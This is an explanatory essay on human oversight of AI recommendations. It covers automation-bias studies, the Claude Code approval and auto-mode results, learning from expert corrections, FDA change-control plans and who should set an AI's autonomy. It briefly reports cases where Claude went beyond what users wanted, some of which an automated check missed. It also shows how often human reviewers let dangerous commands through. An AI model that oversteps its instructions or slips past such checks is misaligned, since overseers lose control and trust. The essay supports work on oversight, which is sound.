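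Whether experts catch an AI's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. A 2026 study in the journal *Radiology*, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had ten readers interpret 60 cases, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the median reader found fell from 71% to 39% with the tool. In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share of women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

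Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less thoroughly at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This fits the idea that readers search less when the AI hasn't marked an image. An AI can make its own mistakes harder to catch and still improve the average result. Radiologists with AI found more cancers overall in the Swedish trial, which doesn't conflict with this study because the study contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does.

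Missing recommendations are a problem for any design built around approval. A trainer can reject a recommended siren, but if the software fails to detect that a trainee is close to fainting, it makes no recommendation for the trainer to review. Psychologists call this an *omission error*. Acting on wrong advice is a *commission error*, the only kind tested in the trial with the 17 trainers.

### Emergency care with and without recommendations

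If recommendations can mislead, a system could show only the relevant information and leave the conclusion to the expert. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared this approach with giving recommendations in a study of 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems.

Participants listened to reports on 12 injured children, each based on a real case, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. They had no help for three cases, and for another three they had a display that organised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, they had the same display plus recommendations that appeared when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

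With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without help (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.8 to 2.0). The two kinds of help didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports giving experts some help but doesn't show that adding recommendations improves decisions more than information alone. Neither kind slowed people down.

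The recommendations probably don't explain the whole improvement. In about 80% of the decisions with recommendations, participants had settled on their final answer before the recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when participants had only the information display, even though the two displays were identical until then.

The wrong recommendations also show why a miss rate needs a baseline. In 71 instances, a wrong recommendation appeared while participants were still working on the case, and in 34 of these (48%, close to the 53% in the trainers' trial) they ended up with the same wrong answer. In 26 of the 34, they had chosen the wrong answer before they saw the recommendation. Only two people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of these experts therefore made their own mistakes, which the system failed to correct. Without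 an unaided comparison, nobody can tell how many of the nine trainers also made the mistake on their own.

### Is an expert with AI better than either alone?

Reviewers also reject good advice, so the errors they catch are only part of their effect on decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations.

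| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, so adding a reviewer to a stronger AI typically made the results worse, while adding AI advice to a stronger person improved them.

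Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement. They discuss a study in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so the AI would have done better by itself. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

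The averages combine experiments with very different results, and most tasks involved choosing from a fixed list in a laboratory. They also don't measure whether reviewers prevent rare disasters, which is often the reason for having a reviewer. Still, the finding is a problem for the usual argument for oversight. As systems improve, a reviewer who only repeats the system's task is more likely to reduce accuracy, so reviewers need to contribute knowledge that the system lacks.

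People who review one case at a time cannot see some errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group worked alone, one had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

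The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as often as they followed the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It had earlier reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), so agreeing with both systems equally often doesn't mean that they obeyed them. They may have paid limited attention to both and used their own preferences, which were also biased.

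Incentives and guidance also matter, because reviewers can hardly be expected to catch an error that nobody has defined as one. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in a task, not on whether the choice was fair. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

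### When overrides help

The best evidence that experts can catch errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, in the US. Staff there decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the case mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. For a time, the tool received wrong data because of a fault, so some of the scores were wrong.

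De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that got the label by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

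This is strong evidence that staff weren't simply following the number, and it comes from real decisions about real children. It is weaker as evidence that they caught errors reliably. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, and outside the highest scores they showed little sign of correcting overestimates. (Many of the errors were small, so some of those investigations may have been sensible anyway.)

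Judges have a worse record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research from Kentucky in which judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

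The most obvious difference is that the hotline staff were correcting a malfunctioning tool, while the judges were overriding one that worked as intended. Experts could improve on a faulty score and still do worse than a sound one. The studies also evaluated decisions differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared them with the corrected score, whereas the bail study was based on how defendants behaved.

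Having information that the system lacks seems to be the next most important factor. Hotline staff heard the call and could open the correct records, so they had evidence of an error. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. Having such information isn't enough, though. In the trainers' trial, the recording showed a trainee under stress, but nine trainers still didn't reject the suggestion.

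Having more time probably helps experts catch wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that hotline staff had time to inspect the records. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw an AI's prediction first were better at moving away from a wrong one when they had longer to decide.

Feedback is poor in both the courts and the hotline, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. A judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and hotline staff may hear nothing more about a call they didn't investigate. A trainer who approves a siren gets better feedback, because they can see the trainee's reaction within seconds.

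The hotline made overriding harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, but staff still declined to investigate a third of the mandatory cases. They may have cared more about the outcome than people in an experiment do. They may also have been more alert to scores that were too low, because missing a child in danger is the mistake they have most reason to fear. That would explain why they caught these errors more often than scores that were too high.

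### What a 93% approval rate means

Many organisations have no record of which recommendations were wrong, so they look at how often people approve them. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

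Such a figure, like the 98.9% adoption rate for insulin advice, shows very little on its own. Suppose that 5% of requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all of those and 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 93% of requests, and so will a careless user who refuses 7% at random. But the careless user will approve 93% of the dangerous requests.

One of Anthropic's two better pieces of evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do push back on some questions, though many probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

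The other is an experiment in which an outside research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers stopped the command, and the other 86% let it through. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

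Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could do them no harm. People protecting their own files may well be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful to bring an 86% miss rate down to an acceptable level.

According to the published counts, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them (5%). They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, so the ones it missed were harder for people to catch too. Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

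A falling number of approvals also may not mean less oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

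### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-studied remedy is to have people **decide before they see the advice**. According to the research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, this makes people accept less AI advice whether it is right or wrong, and they find such systems less useful. The emergency-care experiment gives an idea of the exchange, because most participants had answered before the recommendation arrived:

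| First answer | Recommendation | Switched to the recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 (6%) |

Late advice rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, but it also left most wrong answers uncorrected. Participants chose when to answer, so this isn't a fair test of the order of answer and advice. Deciding before seeing the advice therefore suits cases where the expert is usually right and the system's errors are dangerous. If the system is much better than the expert, deciding first loses a good deal of accuracy.

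This remedy also takes time. In another experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, people under time pressure were faster when they saw the advice first, and about equally accurate. The participants weren't experts in the task, but the result is another reason to keep the remedy for decisions that allow more time.

**Planted errors** are the most convincing way to measure a miss rate, as the experiments with trainers, radiologists and software testers show. It is less clear that they make reviewers more careful, because those experiments didn't compare reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who didn't. A precise estimate also requires many planted errors. If reviewers miss about half of 100, the true miss rate could still be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

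Planted errors must never take effect. In the Claude Code experiment, only the text of the request was dangerous, and approving it had no effect. A training centre could do the same with a false siren recommendation, but a radiotherapy department should use practice cases. The errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy to spot, the measured miss rate will be too low and the department will think it is safer than it is.

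The evidence for making fewer requests is that the software testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions but only 5% later. Anthropic doesn't say whether it varied the number of earlier requests at random, so people in long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fewer requests may prevent attention from getting worse, but they can't be enough by themselves, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

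Auto mode takes this approach further by letting an automated check handle routine requests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The automated check sees the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't influence its decision. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Withholding the explanation would be useful for human reviewers too. The trainers saw a reason with every suggestion, and Pretolesi and colleagues suspect that the reasons helped to persuade them. It would be easy to test showing the pulse trace before the reason.

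Requiring people to give reasons for their decisions has the least direct support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But Mastrianni and colleagues report that eye doctors disliked a system that asked them to justify certain decisions, because it added work. Several participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' own study feared legal trouble if they disagreed with a documented recommendation.

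Many systems ask for a reason only when someone refuses a recommendation, which makes accepting easier. It would be better to make refusing a siren recommendation quick and to ask for reasons after a random sample of approvals, since the answers can be informative. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their rating. Some changed it because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

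### Will experts still be able to check?

The hotline staff who caught wrong scores had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with scores, would do as well. Their data can't answer this question, but the answer affects how long staff will keep catching wrong scores.

Experienced people may lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, and new people may never acquire them. The second risk may be worse because inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments. Juniors who learn by agreeing with the system may not become the experienced reviewers needed to keep it safe. One surgical resident in the emergency-care study described the feeling as "more 'learning from the AI' than the other way around".

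How the system presents its advice seems to affect learning. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only the AI's explanations and had to draw their own conclusions learned more than people without AI, but those who decided first and then saw a recommendation did not. This is a reason to withhold recommendations from learners, even when a recommendation would improve the decision at hand, as long as a supervisor is there to catch mistakes.

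None of these experiments followed the same experts long enough to show whether their skills fade. A training centre could check by switching the recommender off for some exercises each month and having trainers rate the trainee's stress unaided. If the trainers' ratings become less accurate over the year, their approval has become a weaker check on the system's stress estimates.

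## What should the system learn from accept, reject and modify?

When a trainer accepts, rejects or modifies a recommendation, that decision determines what happens in one exercise. If developers also train the system on the decision, it affects later exercises, including those run by other trainers. In Herrmann's terms, training on logged interventions turns them into a lasting reconfiguration, possibly without anyone having decided to make one.

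The three answers reveal different amounts:

| Answer | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The trainer let the siren go ahead | Whether the trainer agreed or hardly looked, and whether another stressor would have been better |
| Reject | The trainer didn't want this siren at this moment | What would have been better, and whether the problem was the noise, the timing or the sensor |
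| Modify | The trainer preferred the changed siren to the proposed one | Whether a still better version existed |

Even a refusal doesn't always mean disagreement. Herrmann describes a plant operator who ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing because she has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction is right. A system that learned from her refusal would wrongly treat the warning as unwanted.

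Herrmann also suggests that a system could respond to a rejection by asking the user which data or rules to change. The answer would make a rejection nearly as informative as a modification. A trainer has no time for such questions during an exercise but could answer them in the debrief.

### What to write down

Here is an invented log entry that a developer could learn from:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
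| Context | Minute 12, trainee treating the airway, stress estimate "low", all sensors working |
| Recommendation | Siren at 80 dB |
| Confidence | 70% that stress will be in the target range one minute later |
| Answer | Modified to 70 dB |
| Reason | "Trainee needs to hear the radio" |
| Delay | 9 seconds |
| Outcome | Stress in the target range after one minute |
| Source | Trainer 4, model version 2.3 |

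The reason may be the most useful field. Without it, the system might learn that trainers dislike loud sirens, when this trainer only wanted the radio to be audible. The delay is harder to interpret. Someone who accepts after half a second has hardly had time to check the pulse trace, but a nine-second delay may mean careful thought or a conversation with the trainee.

The outcome belongs to the 70 dB siren. Nobody knows what the 80 dB siren would have done.

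### Refused changes have no outcome

Suppose the system recommends 100 sirens. The trainer accepts 80, and 64 of those bring stress into the target range. The trainer rejects the other 20, so they never sound and their effect is unknown. The expert's decisions therefore determine which cases have an outcome to learn from, which is known as the *selective labels* problem.

| | If none of the refused sirens would have worked | If all of them would have worked |
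|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Successes if every siren had sounded | 64 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Successes in the log | 64 of 80 | 64 of 80 |

The log is the same whether the trainer's refusals were perfect or useless. A model trained on the accepted sirens would learn that about 80% of them work. If the training centre dropped sign-off because of this figure, the real rate could be as low as 64%, because the bad sirens the trainer had been refusing would now go ahead.

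Randomizing some decisions is a partial remedy. Experts first list changes that would be acceptable to make or skip, such as playing a quiet siren when all the sensors are working and the trainee looks well. The software then randomly applies or withholds each of these changes, while a second trainer privately notes whether they would have accepted it. The trainer in charge can still stop the siren. The log then includes outcomes for some changes that the second trainer would have refused. It also records how often stress reaches the target range without a siren, which is missing from the accepted cases.

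This takes a lot of exercises. With 100 cases in each group and success rates near 50%, the estimated difference could still be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The results also apply only to mild changes, because nobody should randomise something like an insulin dose that a doctor considers dangerous. The most important refusals probably involve these more serious changes.

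Independent review can cover those cases. Other experts judge a mix of accepted and rejected recommendations without seeing the first expert's answer. This shows whether the experts agree, but not what would have happened if the first expert had decided differently, and a faulty sensor may mislead all of them. In radiotherapy, software can calculate the dose that a rejected plan would have delivered to the anatomy in the scan, but no such calculation exists for a siren.

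### Coactive learning

A modification avoids part of the problem because it provides a direct comparison between the system's proposal and the user's version. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a way to learn from such comparisons. The user only has to supply an option better than the system's proposal, not the best possible one.

The system describes each option *y* in context *x* by a list of numbers, φ(*x*, *y*), called features. It also keeps a list of weights, *w*, one for each feature. The simplest algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, starts with all weights at zero and repeats four steps:

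1. Observe the context *x*.
2. Multiply each option's features by the weights, add them up, and propose the option *y* with the highest total.
3. Receive the user's improved version, *ȳ*.
4. Add the features of the user's version to the weights and subtract those of the proposal: *w* ← *w* + φ(*x*, *ȳ*) − φ(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the weights have reached 0.5 for noise and 0.2 for social pressure. The system proposes a loud siren, and the trainer replaces it with an uncooperative bystander. The new weights are 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.3 for noise and 0.2 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.0 for social pressure.

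| Stressor | Noise | Social pressure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud siren | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| Quiet siren | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Uncooperative bystander | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The quiet siren also lost points, although the trainer expressed no view on it. Learning about features lets the system generalise from few answers, but sometimes wrongly. If the trainer chose the bystander because the trainee needed to hear the radio, and no feature represents the radio, the system has learned to avoid noise in every exercise. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) traces this weakness to coactive learning's assumption that the user and the system both have access to all the relevant features. The paper proposes letting users critique examples as well as improve them.

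This algorithm learns nothing from an acceptance, because *ȳ* and *y* are the same and the update is zero. A plain rejection can count as a modification if the options include "leave the exercise as it is".

### What the guarantee promises

*Regret* is the difference in value, to the user, between the best option and the one proposed. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret after *T* proposals:

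average regret ≤ (1 / (α*T*)) × Σ*ξ*ₜ + 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (α√*T*)

- *w*\* is the list of weights that describes the user's true preferences, and ‖*w*\*‖ is its length.
- *R* is the greatest possible length of an option's feature list.
- α is the share of the possible improvement that the user's version achieves. If α is 0.5, each correction closes at least half the gap to the best option.
- *ξ*ₜ is the amount by which the answer at step *t* falls short of that standard.

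The proof compares the length of the weights with their movement towards *w*\*. The length can't exceed 2*R*√*T*, because each update has limited size and never points in the direction the weights already favour. Each improvement by the user moves the weights towards *w*\* by exactly the value of that improvement. Together these facts limit the total improvement to 2*R*‖*w*\*‖√*T*. Since each correction closes at least a share α of the gap, dividing by α*T* gives the second term of the bound.

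If *R* and ‖*w*\*‖ are both 1, α is 0.5 and there are no shortfalls, the limit is 4/√*T*. That is 0.4 after 100 recommendations and 0.2 after 400, compared with a largest possible regret of 2. Halving the limit takes four times as many recommendations. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√*T* rate in general.

If a trainer accepts a poor siren without looking, the siren's whole regret is added to the first term, and more data won't remove it if trainers keep accepting carelessly at the same rate.

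**The guarantee also applies to the trainer's preferences, which may differ from what helps the trainee learn.** If trainers enjoy dramatic scenarios, the algorithm will supply them. The log includes an outcome field to detect this mismatch.

People seem able to supply the improvements the method needs. In a study of 16 students searching the web, Shivaswamy and Joachims took the results each student had clicked and moved them to the top of the list. Independent assessors rated the new order better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The clicks remained informative even when the researchers had reversed the order of the original results. Expert edits during an emergency exercise might be more or less reliable than clicks.

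Some edits will be mistakes, so a system shouldn't treat each one as certain evidence of what the user prefers. *POLAR* (2022), a framework for robots such as exoskeletons, models a user's suggestion as a noisy sign that the user prefers it to the robot's action. It combines the likelihoods of all the suggestions, so a single odd correction needn't reverse what many others support.

### Imitating an expert in the system's own situations

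Coactive learning is one of several ways to learn from corrections. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) shows that it fits within a more general approach for robotics, in which the system tries to match an expert's actions. Learning to do this from recordings is called *imitation learning*.

Recordings of experienced trainers contain few examples of how to calm a trainee who is close to panic, because these trainers rarely let a trainee get that far. A system that learns only from these recordings may add one stressor too many and reach a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make another mistake. Suppose each of 20 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong, and after the first wrong decision all later ones are wrong too. On average, about two of the 20 decisions will be wrong, compared with 0.2 if the system could recover at once.

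DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published the method in 2011. For the siren system, it would work like this:

1. Train a first version on recordings of expert trainers.
2. Let this version choose stressors, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new version on everything.
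5. Repeat with the new version.

The expert now gives advice about situations that the system's own mistakes create. But step 2 requires letting an immature system make those mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when the system controls a patient's insulin. The expert also can't see what would have happened if the system had followed the advice.

In takeover methods, the expert watches the system and takes control when things start to go wrong. The system then trains on what the expert did before handing control back. These examples still begin in situations the system reached, but the expert limits the harm. A trainer who switches off the recommender for five minutes and picks stressors by hand would provide such data.

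The system shouldn't count the lack of intervention just before a takeover as approval. Suppose a trainer steps in at 14:05 because of a siren that started at 14:04. A system that treats every uninterrupted decision as correct would learn to repeat the siren. Takeovers also happen only when someone notices a problem, so a mistake that experts tend to miss produces no training data.

### Whose habits does it learn?

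Both methods learn from a person, and experts disagree. If a second trainer in the coactive example changes the bystander back to the loud siren, the weights return to exactly 0.5 and 0.2, as if neither trainer had answered.

If one trainer answers more often than the others, the system learns mostly from that trainer's habits. Suppose one trainer answers 300 of 400 recommendations for loud noises and refuses 80% of them, while another answers 100 and refuses 20%. The combined refusal rate is 65%, much closer to the first trainer's rate than to the second's. If the system then stops recommending loud noises, it collects no more evidence about whether they work, so the first trainer's habit can become self-confirming.

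Developers can limit each trainer's influence on the shared model or learn a separate adjustment for each trainer. Separate adjustments make the system pleasant to use, but trainees may get different exercises depending on which trainer is on duty. Several trainers need to judge the same cases to show how much they differ, because one trainer may have had more nervous trainees than another.

What trainers disagree about also matters. If two trainers read a trainee's stress differently, better evidence might settle the disagreement. If they disagree about how hard training should be, averaging their answers would hide a decision that the training centre should make openly, for example by setting a target stress level.

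### How giving feedback affects trust

Asking experts for corrections may also change what they think of the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In each, the system was right 80% of the time and never changed, though many participants were told that their feedback would update it.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether software had found the faces in 90 photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. In the second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the software classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that mattered most. One group gave no feedback, one corrected the subject and rated the words, and one also chose better words.

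| | Faces | Textbook passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | No significant effect of the kind of feedback | No significant effect |
| Estimated accuracy | Lower with corrections, but not significantly | No significant effect |
| Change over three rounds | Everyone's estimates fell | Everyone's estimates rose |

In the new analysis, giving feedback on the faces had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The abstract says it lowered both, but that result came from the team's earlier study. People who corrected boxes did perceive a larger decline in the system over time than people who only marked errors. Two of the four groups in this experiment came from the earlier study, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

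Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors makes them memorable, whereas choosing relevant words feels more like shaping the system to one's own thinking. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether the system gave reasons. In the textbook experiments, even people who gave no feedback believed the system was improving, so feedback can't explain that belief.

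Users are poor judges of whether a system has improved, so a trainer's impression that the recommender "has learned" is no substitute for a test. Trainers should also know what happens to their answers. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision-maker less if the decision-maker ignored their input.

### Who approves the retrained system?

A system that updates after every answer could behave differently by the end of an exercise, and nobody would have checked the new version. The alternative is to collect answers, train a candidate version, and test it before release, but this slows learning. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound, updating after every *k* answers multiplies the second term by √*k*, so updating once per 100 answers makes that term ten times as large. For a system that affects people's safety, testing each version is usually worth the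 slower learning.

The trainers whose answers shaped the new version shouldn't be the only people who approve it. If they also label the test cases, a version that copies their mistakes will pass. Someone else should set the test and choose the pass mark before seeing the results.

The US has a formal version of this arrangement for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise specified future changes when it reviews the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's current non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out how they will be developed, tested and released,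 and assess their impact.

The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers both updates that people carry out and updates that software makes automatically. In a hypothetical example, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was previously too little data.

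If the manufacturer collects the data, follows the planned tests, and meets the limits on harmful events and patient outcomes, it releases the update at the relevant sites and tells users what has changed, with no new application to the FDA. The authorisation covers the test as well as the change, so the manufacturer needs a new application if it has to measure the model against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, even though the plan listed the change itself.

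A second example, software that warns of a patient's collapse, shows how to stop small losses from adding up. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, but its ability to detect a collapse must stay within a fixed margin of the *original* device's. If each update could instead be two percentage points worse than the previous version, five updates could lower detection by ten points without failing a test.

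The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to roll back an update. Departing from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that the current edition still includes example scenarios and explains when a change needs a new application.

Such plans already cover the kinds of system that redraw treatment plans and control insulin. In June 2026, GE HealthCare (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its software for outlining organs for radiotherapy, together with a plan. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026) reports that the plan should help extend the software to more parts of the body and types of scan. The FDA has also cleared a plan for a Medtronic algorithm that pauses an insulin pump when glucose is low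 or likely to become low. According to Innolitics, a pause lasts between 30 minutes and two hours, and the user can restart the insulin at any time.

Other countries may adopt similar rules. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so. Rules for generative AI devices are less settled, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess these devices and monitor them after release.

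Under these plans, the doctors and patients who use a device have no say in its updates. The manufacturer tests the new version and decides whether it passes, though the FDA recommends telling users about changes that affect them. A hospital that wants its own check would have to test the new version on its own cases.

The siren system probably isn't a medical device, but a training centre could write a similar plan. The plan might let retraining adjust the volume and timing of existing stressors, but not add new ones. Before each release, three trainers whose answers weren't used to train the system could independently judge 200 recorded situations. The lead trainer would approve the new version only if it matched these judgements at least as often as the original did, and would keep the old version ready in case the new one did worse in live exercises.

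## When should an AI system get more or less autonomy, and who decides?

After six months of approving every siren, a training centre may want to let the system start the quiet ones without approval. The centre then has to decide whether the system's record is good enough, who may grant this permission and who may withdraw it. Similar decisions arise during a session when the trainer is overloaded or a sensor fails.

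### Three ways to change the level

With adaptable automation, the trainer sets the level of automation. She knows things that sensors can't detect, such as her plan to let this trainee struggle for the next ten minutes, and the level won't surprise her because she chose it. But Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, point out that changing the settings gives an already overloaded pilot another task. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research that found people tend to misjudge their own workload and performance, and a finding that letting users set the level improved overall performance only to a limited extent.

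With adaptive automation, the system decides how much to automate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes this as a control loop. One program estimates how demanding the tasks are, and another estimates how much the person can handle, based on performance, body signals or the person's own ratings. The system then takes over tasks or gives them back to keep the workload in a suitable range. In air traffic management, the review reports, automation triggered by controllers' brain activity significantly reduced their workload in demanding periods and improved their performance.

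This shows that the extra help was useful, but not that a program should choose when to give it. Controllers who could switch on the same help themselves might have done just as well.

The timing of the switches matters too. *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for human-robot teams, warns that switching too rarely may not improve performance, while constant switching would make the system hard to follow. Using two thresholds helps keep small fluctuations in workload from switching control back and forth. For example, automation might take over when estimated workload passes 80% and hand back control only when it falls below 60%. Handing tasks back also helps pilots stay aware, because highly automated flying can leave them bored and disengaged. Vogl and colleagues therefore describe systems that reduce automation when workload is low.

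A compromise is to let the system change its level of autonomy within limits the expert has set. The safest version lets the system reduce its own autonomy at any time but requires a person's consent to increase it. This is because an unjustified increase can harm a trainee, while an unnecessary reduction usually wastes some of the trainer's time.

Reducing the system's autonomy creates work for the trainer. Adaptive automation gives the system more to do when the trainer is overloaded, but the lopsided rule gives it less to do when its data are poor, and both conditions can occur at once. If an electrode comes loose while the trainer is helping a second trainee, the system should stop proposing stressors and leave the exercise as it is until she has time, rather than send her every decision.

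Somebody also has to control the limits. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat changing an approval rule as one more action for which someone needs authority. For the siren system, a training centre might divide that authority like this:

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Reduce autonomy during a session | Any trainer, or the system |
| Restore it after a cut | A trainer, once the cause is fixed |
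| Let the system start quiet sirens alone from now on | The lead trainer, after reviewing the record |
| Change the standard that the record has to meet | The training centre, but not the software's developer |

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI app issues new prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

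| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The app prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician |

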